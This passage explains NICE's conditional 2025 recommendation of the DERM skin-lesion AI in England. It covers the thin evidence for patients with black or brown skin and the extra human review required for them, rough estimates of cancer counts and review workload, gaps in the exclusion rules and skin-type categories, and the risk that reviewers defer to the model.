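Hospitals can look for warning signs before they have enough confirmed diagnoses to measure a model's sensitivity. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring alerts, overrides, delays and complaints as well as accuracy. If doctors override the model for 5% of patients in most groups but 25% in one, the hospital can investigate the difference. Overrides are an imperfect guide because doctors who trust a biased model won't override it.

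### Conditional use for suspected skin cancer

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the English health service on which treatments and technologies to use. In May 2025, NICE recommended a skin cancer model called DERM for a three-year trial period. DERM assesses magnified photographs of lesions after a GP has referred a patient urgently. If it classifies a lesion as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist's review. But if the patient has black or brown skin, a health professional must also review the case.

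The safeguard is needed because there is so little evidence for these patients. The August 2024 draft of NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) put their share of the data at around 3%. Of two DERM studies, one included no people with black skin, and in the other they made up 1% of participants. In more recent company data, DERM missed no cancers in people with skin types V–VI, but NICE's committee considered the dataset too small.

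A rough calculation shows why. The company had usable outcomes for 27,747 lesions assessed by a recent version of DERM. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, and fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancers occur in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. At those rates, the dataset would include at most about eight cancers in these groups. Even if DERM had found all eight, it could miss up to about a third of such cancers in future.

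The extra review should take little time, because the group is small and DERM is expected to discharge only some of its patients. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives an expected discharge rate of around 30%. If 30 of every 1,000 patients have black or brown skin, DERM would discharge about nine of them at that rate. Only those nine would need an extra review, because a dermatologist would see the other 21 anyway.

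Even so, the hospital needs somebody to do the reviews. NICE cites a 2021 report that found 159 full-time vacancies for consultant dermatologists in England and at least 10 hospital trusts with none. Review may also reduce the model's benefit for these patients. In a study at two hospital trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions to discharge. But review might raise sensitivity across all patients from 95% to about 98%, so the service would miss about 20 of every 1,000 cancers instead of 50. That estimate may not hold for darker skin, on which the company says health professionals are less accurate.

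DERM also shows how exclusion rules can affect groups unequally. It does not assess lesions on the palms or soles, which are more common in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups and have a higher risk of cancer. Patients with these lesions usually go directly to a dermatologist. The rule is sensible, but it means that DERM's accuracy figures for dark skin will leave out some of the most important cases. The safeguard also has a gap, because NICE describes types I–III as white skin and types V–VI as black or brown skin but does not assign type IV to either group. DERM may therefore discharge people with type IV skin without an extra review.

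At first, NICE's committee recommended only more research. After objections, a panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for such decisions, and the final guidance allowed DERM's use while the company gathers evidence. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) requires the company to collect data on DERM's accuracy in skin types V–VI. NICE will check progress every year and may withdraw the guidance if the study falls behind. Without these results, the committee cannot recommend DERM for routine use. The company therefore has a commercial reason to fill the gap, which it might not have under an ordinary selective release.

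Three years may be too short to collect 100 cancers in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. England had more than 650,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24. At the rates above, that many referrals would include at most about 195 such cancers a year. To reach 100 in three years, DERM would have to assess at least a sixth of all urgent referrals in England, and more once ineligible lesions are excluded.

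The conditions are also weaker than a legal restriction. NICE expects professionals to take the guidance, last updated in March 2026, fully into account, but the guidance does not override their judgement about individual patients. Withdrawing the guidance would not by itself ban the device.

The extra review also depends on the reviewer judging the lesion independently. A clinician who sees that DERM has classified a lesion as benign may be more likely to call it benign too. NICE suggests that the company track how often clinicians disagree with DERM's classifications, since a falling rate could mean that reviewers are deferring to the model. Hospitals could reduce this risk by having reviewers record their own assessment before they see DERM's classification.
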